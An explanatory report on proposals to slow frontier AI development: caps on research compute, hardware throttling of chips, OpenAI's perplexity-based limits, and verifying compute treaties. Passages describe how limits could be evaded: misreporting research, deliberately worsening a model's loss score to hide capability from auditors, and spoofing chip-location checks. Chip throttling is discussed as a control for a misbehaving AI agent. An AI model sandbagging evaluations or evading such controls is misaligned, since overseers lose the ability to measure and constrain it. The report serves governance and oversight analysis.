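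Three months earlier, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explained how the group models limits of this kind. In its scenario, companies have just fully automated software engineering, a milestone the group calls Automated Coder. The government then requires each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for capabilities. Lifland and colleagues assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly would. They entered these shares into the group's forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two of the group's forecasters about how fast AI would otherwise progress.

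A cap's effect depends a good deal on when it starts. Team members' median forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect earlier limits to lengthen the time before that milestone but to do less to lengthen the period of rapid progress after it. If they are right, part of the year gained by a cap in January 2027 might come before AI systems can automate software engineering.

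A much cruder calculation gives a delay of the same order. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% divides it by 4.4, which is slightly more than two halvings and would cause a delay of about seven months.

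That calculation treats research compute like total compute and ignores that AI researchers could speed up their own improvement, so it can't confirm the estimate of a year. But it explains why cutting research compute by more than three-quarters need not slow progress by three-quarters. As ChinaTalk points out, each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous one took.

### Limiting speed and limiting level

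A research cap slows AI progress but does not limit how capable AI can eventually become. A company that keeps 15% of its compute for capabilities will continue to improve its models and, unless it meets a technical obstacle, will eventually build the same system it would have built sooner without the cap. A ceiling on capability level, such as MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, is meant to prevent anyone from building that system while the ceiling is in place.

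Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limits that differ in the same way. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for federal legislation that include "speed limits", as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls them. A few hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

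A cap on a share is also a loose limit on speed, because the total grows. The combined capacity of AI chips from the major designers has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to the Croatian magazine Mreža in *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Suppose one company's compute grows at that rate, from a starting total of 100 units:

| Years after the cap starts | Total compute | Capabilities research at 66% | Capabilities research at 15% |
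|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66 | 15 |
| 1 | 330 | 218 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,089 | 719 | 163 |
| 3 | 3,594 | 2,372 | 539 |

The capped company returns to its original 66 units of research compute after ln(66/15) / ln(3.3) ≈ 1.24 years, or about 15 months. Its research compute grows as fast as it would have without the cap, but stays about 15 months behind. To hold research at 15 units, the authority would have to lower the permitted share to 4.5% after one year and 1.4% after two.

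Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Capping capabilities research at 15% of the 2026 bill would have allowed about $1.34 billion for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that a year earlier the company spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use combined. So even a strict cap could have left Anthropic with about as much research money as it had the year before.

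Lifland and colleagues list absolute limits and taxes among the possible designs. An absolute limit would stop research compute from growing. Capabilities would still rise, though more slowly, because researchers with the same number of chips next year would start with everything they learned this year.

Lifland and colleagues also object that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have the time later, when haste is more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. The timing is probably poor because AI systems get more out of each chip as they become better at research, so the same share of compute produces faster progress.

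### Other ways to slow research

The August paper describes four options for the American government, one of which is the 70% and 25% minimums. The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could, for example, require companies to use all their compute to serve customers until it had better rules ready.

Another option is to limit which AI systems a company may use in its research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each new model helps build the next. A company that could otherwise start using a better AI researcher every two months would complete nine cycles in eighteen months, but only two with a nine-month wait. In the group's model, this rule leads to faster progress than the compute minimums at low levels of capability and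 slower progress at high ones, which is closer to the timing the group wants.

Under the age rule, the public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society time to respond. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little downside. But an auditor would have to look at what an AI system was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Lifland and colleagues recommend either this rule or the compute minimums, not both.

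Their last option is to limit risk itself, for example to less than a 1% chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. They think this would be the best regime if governments could run it well. Unlike a limit on compute, it would give companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods. But assessors would have to make difficult judgements under pressure from the companies, and a government could use those judgements against a company it disliked.

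IFP has proposed a conditional version of reallocation. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only companies that passed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff from that work to other uses, such as running existing models and developing applications.

### Where capabilities research could move

Unlike a limit on large training runs, a cap on research share also covers small experiments. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continued its smaller-scale research. UA.News reported that Amodei acknowledged this research would make up some of the lost time.

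Companies could still evade a cap on research compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worry most that companies will use compute outside their own accounts or classify capabilities research as something else. Even with robust auditing, they expect an error of about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

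Customers could also do capabilities research outside the cap, which doesn't restrict the compute that serves them. Some customers develop AI themselves, and one of them could pay for access to a strong model and use it for this research, while the seller recorded the compute as ordinary service.

The wide definition of capabilities compute makes misclassification harder, but it also limits some safety research. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. The definition counts this work as capabilities research, so it would have to share the 15% with all other capabilities research. A narrower definition would exempt it, but companies would then have a strong incentive to describe more of their research as safety work.

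The two sides can easily disagree about what such a commitment covers. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. Critics took this as a promise to its Superalignment team, but the company later said it had always meant safety work across the whole organisation.

Lifland and colleagues try to avoid most of these judgements by requiring publication. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would pay for all of the work and share the results with its competitors. But companies that have to publish their code may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and start the safety minimum at around 5%, low enough that spending all of it on capabilities would do little harm. The minimum would rise to 25% only after auditors had seen the rules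 work.

Reallocation also leaves the chips in place. In the table above, a company that dropped its cap after two years could raise its research compute from 163 units to 719 almost at once. Lifland and colleagues call such spare capacity "dry tinder". They worry about it mostly in international agreements, which could last long enough for a lot of it to build up and could then collapse.

### Slowing the chips themselves

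*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes controls that would let an authority slow AI work on a chip while the chip is running. The controls are meant for an AI agent that misbehaves or a person who misuses one, rather than a company that is advancing too fast, but in principle they could also enforce a speed limit.

A chip that runs a language model has to move huge amounts of data between its memory and the circuits that do the multiplication. The four proposed controls restrict that movement. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. One reduces the cache's usable space, another delays each request to it, and the third limits how often it can respond. The fourth control limits how many sections each processing core can use at once in its own small memory.

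The effect depends on what the model is doing. When it reads a prompt, a phase called prefill, it processes many tokens together. When it writes an answer, a phase called decode, it produces them one at a time. Ma and Forzani cut each resource to an eighth, or made the delay eight times as long, and found these falls in speed:

| Control | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less space in the cache | 80% | 3% |
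| Longer delay before the cache responds | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% fall in speed makes work take five times as long. If a request normally takes two seconds to read and eight to answer, delaying the cache would raise the total from ten seconds to about 42, while shrinking the cache would raise it to only about 18. An authority that wanted to slow every kind of use would have to combine controls. Most pairs of controls overlap, so together they slow the chip by less than their separate effects would suggest, although a few pairs reinforce each other.

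Unlike a shutdown, the controls would let an authority slow a suspicious system a little while it investigated, without having to be sure that the system was dangerous. They would also let other work on the chip continue. Ma and Forzani tested six programs unrelated to language models, in areas such as scientific computing and graphics, and found that the three cache controls slowed them far less than they slowed AI. The control on core memory also spared most of them, with one exception. Switching off processing cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

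Nobody has built a chip with these controls. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100 and used a real one only to check which operations were typical. They added up the simulated times of the main operations for three complete language models, including DeepSeek-V3. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an A100. (Ma and Forzani give 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.) They estimate that each control would need at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible addition.

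The simulations covered only models answering requests, so how much the controls would slow a training run is unknown. Chips already in data centres would not have the controls, and a developer could move its work to them. The design also assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, and it does not specify how to detect a dangerous system.

### Less capable, or only later?

Ma and Forzani argue that a throttled AI system must either take longer to produce the same output or switch to a weaker model that runs faster. They count both as reductions in capability because they define capability by speed as well as quality.

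On a task without a deadline, a slower system gets the same result later. A model that needs 10 hours to find a flaw in a program would need 50 hours at a fifth of the speed. Similarly, if a developer's chips trained at a fifth of their speed, a 12-week training run would take 60 weeks and produce an equally capable model. This is one reason to pair a limit on running speed with a limit on total compute, as Aguirre does. An owner could also use five times as many chips to handle as many requests as before, although each answer would probably still be slow.

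When time is short, a system's speed affects what it can do. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and has ten minutes to exploit a flaw before a defender closes it. At full speed it can reason for 60,000 tokens, but at a fifth of the speed it can reason for only 12,000. Models often do better with longer reasoning, so the slower system would fail at some attacks that the faster one could carry out. Defenders would also have more time to notice and respond.

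Switching to a weaker model lowers capability, but the effect wears off as methods improve. MIRI cites a trend in which the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. If the compute needed to run such a model fell as fast, about 18 months of progress would cancel out a fivefold slowdown. The throttled chip could then run a model as capable as the one its owner had given up, at the original speed.

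## Limits on how well a model predicts text

Compute per training run, the share of compute spent on research and the speed of chips are all inputs, and better methods get more capability out of each. OpenAI has instead proposed limiting how accurately a model predicts text, which is a result of training. A developer with better methods would reach this limit using less compute.

### What OpenAI proposed

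On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* on OpenAI's website. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to pass the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before its answer and look for signs of misbehaviour.

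Eight days later, in the statement from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and again wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor their models, which has become harder as models have grown more capable.

The first limit has no number yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no date either. He also left open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. So OpenAI has proposed what to limit and a condition for raising the limit, but not a cap that anyone could apply today.

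Pachocki favors this parameter because he thinks pre-training creates a model's latent abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, but OpenAI has tracked the same kind of prediction error for years. He also thinks AI systems could produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training methods as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring will keep up.

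### Calculating log-perplexity

To calculate log-perplexity, a developer looks up, for each token of the test text, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 90%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and their average is 0.73. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average, or about 2.1. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, about the same as in a choice between 2.1 equally likely tokens. One divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, 48%.

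The conversions below assume natural logarithms, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also uses to explain OpenAI's chart. (With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's 0.99 would be a perplexity of 2.0 instead of 2.7.) The log-perplexities and the abilities are Pachocki's:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Mean probability of the right token | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
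| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot name |

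A lower score means a better model, so a limit of 0.70 would forbid models that score below 0.70. Pachocki singles out the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but does not propose it as the first limit.

The numbers are close together, considering how different the models are. A difference of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a file of 1,000 tokens, so the better model assigns the whole file a probability e^10, or about 22,000, times higher. A limit on this scale would still have to be precise to the second decimal place, because only 0.06 to 0.08 separates the mathematical breakthroughs from the next expected set of abilities.

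### Private data and a second company's score

Hindustan Times and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* report that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pre-training. Outsiders cannot check the figures because they have neither the code nor the base models (models as they are after pre-training). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

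Microsoft has published one score on the same text. It tested its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's permission and got 0.819, a perplexity of about 2.27. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said this was close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the two companies' numbers were directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens in the same way.

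Microsoft's test shows that a second company can apply the measure to its own model, but it doesn't confirm the scores OpenAI published for its models. Microsoft also isn't a typical rival. It owns shares in OpenAI and holds a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data a special case.

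Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan showed it next to OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Anthropic's chief executive prefers thresholds on capabilities themselves.

### Better pre-training methods count towards the limit

If methods become E times as efficient, the simplest scaling law becomes L = k × (E × C)^(−a), where E × C is the effective compute. Unlike a compute cap, which restricts only C, a limit on L caps effective compute. If E quadruples, the developer reaches the limit with a quarter of the compute.

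According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days and claims that its pre-training was 4 to 12 times as efficient, in FLOP, as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. If so, under the same compute cap, Microsoft could reach a loss that a developer using DeepSeek's methods would need 4 to 12 times as much compute to reach. A loss limit would stop both at the same loss. Microsoft made the comparison itself, so the exact factor is uncertain.

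OpenAI's recent progress also involves both compute and methods. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. However, the scores cover only 13 models, and the second line is based on the few that came after February 2026.

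OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that a one-off catch-up explains most of it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which gives some support to the claim that pre-training had stalled (cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

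If gw is right, the past year's rate of progress is a poor guide to how soon models would reach a limit. Raschka would like to see a chart of loss against training FLOP, which would help separate the contributions of methods and compute.

A loss limit stops developers from using better methods in a finished model but doesn't stop them from discovering more. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project call this stock of unused progress an overhang. Someone could steal it, or a company that broke the agreement could use it to catch up very quickly. They would therefore also restrict research into pre-training methods. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up some overhang, as compute reallocation does with chips. An overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress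 later takes away more time than the limit gained.

### Does the same loss mean the same ability?

The best experimental support for loss as a control parameter is from 2024, before reinforcement learning on reasoning became a large part of training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested versions saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion on different amounts of text. The tests were 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese, ranging from general knowledge to school mathematics.

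Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and however much text they had trained on. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems), every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. Du and colleagues found the same pattern on the exam questions when they used measures that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the pattern.

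A limit on loss depends on this result, which implies that a developer can't get around the limit by choosing a different model size or training for longer. However, all the models in the main experiment trained on the same mixture of text, with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and nearly the same design, whereas rival companies use different text, tokenizers and designs. The value of 2.2 also can't be compared with OpenAI's loss values, because the two groups measured loss on different text.

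Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict every ability of a better model by extrapolating from models with higher loss. Pachocki similarly says that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level in OpenAI's own series. Loss may therefore be a good quantity to limit, even though the evidence doesn't show where to set the limit. Officials setting it would face the same uncertainty as those choosing a number of FLOP.

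Mowshowitz raises a further doubt about the 0.76 level. The mathematical results came after an upgrade to a model with lower loss, but OpenAI's models were improving in most other ways at the same time. The results therefore don't show how much of the jump came from the lower loss, or whether another company's model would make the same jump at 0.76.

Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It averages over all tokens, most of which have little to do with a dangerous ability. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a test require difficult reasoning, and a new model raises their probability from 10% to 50%. The average loss falls by 0.02 × ln 5, or about 0.03. It would fall by nearly the same amount if the probability of every correct token were multiplied by about 1.03, a change a user might never notice.

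Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned that how well a model predicts text lacks a link to specific tasks. They think this makes it harder to decide when to impose a limit, but that the case for slowing down now is already clear. Someone who wants a limit only where a particular danger begins, such as help with biological weapons, would need other tests to find that point.

### Different tokenizers and different texts

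Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so models that predict text equally well can have different log-perplexities. Suppose company A's tokens average four bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English text or code), and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80, or 0.80 / 4 = 0.20 per byte. If company B's tokens average five bytes and its model predicts the same text equally well, its log-perplexity is 0.20 × 5 = 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, B's model would look worse than GPT-3.5 and A's would look far better than GPT-4.

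A company could also get around a limit of 0.80 by using longer tokens. A model that scored 0.75 with four-byte tokens would break the rule. If the company retrained it with five-byte tokens and it predicted text equally well, it would score about 0.94 and comply.

Suleyman suggests using bits per byte instead, which is the log-perplexity divided by the average number of bytes per token, and by ln 2 to convert from natural logarithms to bits. This is about 0.29 for both A and B. *The weighted perplexity benchmark*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an equivalent correction for perplexity itself. It converts B's perplexity to A's scale by raising it to the power n_B / n_A, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of tokens that A's and B's tokenizers produce from the same text. A 20,000-byte text is 5,000 tokens for A and 4,000 for B, so B's perplexity of 2.72 becomes 2.72^0.8 ≈ 2.23, the same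 as A's.

The problem may even affect OpenAI's own series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o and its successors, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for the change. If the newer tokens are longer on average, uncorrected scores would understate the later models' improvement.

Measuring prediction in bits per byte corrects for differences in token length, but the score still depends on which text is used. A model trained on more code will predict code better, and Ord has objected that recent models concentrate more on code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the *Paloma* benchmark from many kinds of text, on the principle that perplexity on one kind should not be assumed to carry over to others.

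The evidence from recent models is more reassuring. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) tested 19 models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three collections correlated strongly, although scores on individual datasets sometimes agreed less well. A shared test with several kinds of text therefore seems feasible, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily.

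### Reasoning improved while loss barely moved

OpenAI's series also contains the strongest evidence against relying on loss alone. Mowshowitz points out that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models learned to work through long problems. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go much below GPT-4's loss, they could probably still have built most of what OpenAI released up to the end of 2025.

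The measure misses this progress partly because OpenAI tests the model after pre-training, before reinforcement learning has taught it to reason. The model must also predict the next token immediately in the test, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering perplexity at all.

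Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on log-perplexity. He used the 19 models, all reasoning models with weights that anyone can download, to fit an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI's measure of general capability) from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At constant log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of their progress would have continued under the limit (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

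Taken at face value, the result means a loss limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress, so one year's gains would take almost two years. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. A limit would also give companies a strong incentive to move compute and researchers they can no longer use for pre-training into post-training, which could push the figure above 52%. But post-training could also run out of latent ability to draw on, which would lower the figure.

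How effective a loss limit would be depends largely on which of these happens. Pachocki's view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has suggests that the gains will eventually stop. But the gains of 2023 to 2025 fit that view and took almost three years to appear, so post-training might keep improving today's better base models for years. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build more capable AI without breaking the limit.

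They still support a limit on loss, though they would prefer other ways of slowing development. The objection shows that the limit is incomplete, but they think developers could start with it and add rules on post-training. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover such rules but doesn't specify any.

### The lowest possible loss

No model can predict text perfectly, because text can often continue in more than one way. A programmer, for example, often has several equally good ways to write the next line. Nobody knows the lowest error a model could reach. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) will improve more slowly, while each small improvement will correspond to a larger increase in intelligence.

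It is hard to space successive limits sensibly without knowing the minimum loss, which no model can remove. A more realistic scaling law that includes this minimum is L = m + k × C^(−a), where L is the loss, m is the minimum and C is effective compute. Suppose developers agree on a limit of 0.70 and later move it to 0.60, and that a is 0.1, a value invented for illustration. If m is 0.20, the removable part of the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40, which takes about nine times as much effective compute. If m is 0.50, the removable part falls from 0.20 to 0.10, which takes about a thousand times as much. Developers who didn't know m would not know whether they had relaxed the limit modestly or enormously.

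### Companies that want a worse score

Under a loss limit, a company would want its strongest model to score badly, which is much easier to arrange than a good score. On most benchmarks companies want to score well, and cheating usually means training on the test questions. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so one such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable in every other respect.

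A less extreme trick would be to halve the probability the model gives to every correct token and move the other half to nonsense tokens. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-perplexity, so a model at 0.70 would score 1.39, and its owner could quickly undo the change. Any competent auditor would notice either trick. Subtler ones could use training data that worsens predictions without doing much harm to useful abilities. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

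Some changes would be hard to classify even with full access. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a text, because that works better. The model's score on ordinary prediction could then get worse for a legitimate reason, and an auditor would have no clear way to determine what the score should have been.

### Applying the limit before a model exists

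A developer can estimate a run's FLOP from its plans, but it can measure loss only once training is under way. It can then measure as often as it likes and stop when the loss reaches the limit. Du and colleagues, for example, saved a version of their larger models about every 43 billion tokens, and a developer could test each saved version. However, measurements during a run somewhat understate how well the model could predict text, because developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training, which lowers the loss further. A company that stopped right at the limit could therefore get below it with a short final stage of training.

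To decide before training whether a model would stay within the limit, the developer would need to forecast its loss. It could train a few small models with the methods and data it planned to use, fit a scaling law to their losses and extend the curve. Suppose runs of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP reach log-perplexities of 1.00 and 0.90. Under the simplest scaling law, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.9, so a run of 10^26 FLOP should reach 0.81. If the limit prohibited losses below 0.80, the developer could plan a run of up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast turns the loss limit into a compute cap, but the cap applies only to this combination of methods and data, and a developer with better methods would get a lower one.

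Small errors in the forecast have large effects. If the loss were 0.01 lower than the curve predicted, the model would reach the limit of 0.80 at 10^26 FLOP, and the rest of the planned run would take the model past it. A regulator could require forecast losses to stay some distance above the limit and use measurements during the run to catch the remaining errors.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other rules would have to mitigate. A forecast of loss covers only the base model, and it doesn't show which new abilities the model will have or how much reinforcement learning will add to them.

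## Verifying that a limit is kept

A limit on compute or on loss restrains rival companies and countries only if each can check that the others keep to it. To check a loss limit, an outsider needs access to the model and a test that gives comparable scores for every company's models. A compute limit is easier to check from outside because training requires physical chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things states could verify now or in the near future. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell who is complying.

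To verify a compute cap, inspectors count chips as factories make and sell them, locate them, check that they stay in declared data centres, and establish what they compute. They then add up the declared work to check that the chip time left unaccounted for is too little for a forbidden run. A gap in an early step weakens every later one, because even perfect records of the declared chips' work would not reveal a warehouse of undeclared chips.

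Two reports rate how ready the methods are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of each method and estimates how long it would take to design and implement. "High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses a different scale, on which "low" means a method has no working prototypes. Both reports come from researchers at MIRI, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

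| Method | What inspectors observe | What they infer | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at manufacture and sale | Factory output, shipments, owners' registrations | How many chips exist and who has them | High, under 1 year (register of owners) | High (shipments), medium (factory inspections) |
| Locating chips by inspection | Chip identifiers and counts | The declared chips are where the owner says | High, under 1 year | High |
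| Locating chips remotely | How quickly a chip answers a signal | The region the chip is in | High, 2–4 years | Low |
| Keeping chips in declared data centres | Gates and camera footage | Nobody has added or removed chips | High, under 2 years (gates) | Medium (moving chips there), high (monitoring them) |
| Limiting the links between chips | Cables and network equipment | Separate groups of chips cannot train one model together | High, under 1 year | High |
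| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether the results match | The job took place as declared | Medium, 1–5 years | Not rated |
| Secure hardware beside or on the chip | Signed reports from the hardware | What the chip computed | Medium, 2–5 years | Low |
| Adding up chip time | Verified work and total capacity | Too little time remains for a forbidden run | Medium, under 1 year | Not rated |

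### Counting and locating the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the leading ones, and inspectors can tell them from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. MIRI's draft treaty would require each chip to be monitored from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared data centre. Owners would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, and a factory where tracking was impossible would have to stop making AI chips.

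Chips already in use are harder to count. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated the world's stock of high-performance AI chips at the low millions and knew of no central record of where they were. Governments would have to build one from sales records, mandatory declarations, interviews with technicians and intelligence work.

Inspectors can confirm the declared location of chips by visiting and checking a random sample of serial numbers. They can also compare a building's power draw with what the declared chips should use, although this works poorly when the building contains both old and new chips, or both AI chips and ordinary computers.

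Countries could check a chip's location remotely instead of visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. Using several servers in different places can narrow the chip's location down to a region, though not to a building.

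The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key. Someone who extracted the key could let another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a capable state from extracting it. This helps explain why remote location has such different ratings in the table. The protocol is simple, but it depends on secure hardware that still needs years of development and testing.

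### Keeping chips in declared data centres

MIRI's draft would give states 120 days to bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities. States would register the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

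Inspectors would then watch the chips with cameras and check what passes through the gates. Arms control inspectors have long used these methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from over 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Inspectors under an AI treaty would use proven equipment, though no agreement yet applies it to AI chips.

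Military and intelligence data centres are an awkward case, because some exceed the size limit without doing any AI work and their owners will not want foreign inspectors inside. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at such sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see the exception as unfair.

### How many chips a forbidden run takes

MIRI chose the 16-chip limit partly by working out how long a cluster of that size would need to break the training limits. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. MIRI assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve half their rated speed. Sixteen H100s then perform

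16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

They reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in about 7.3 days, and the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. With 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, both times would double.

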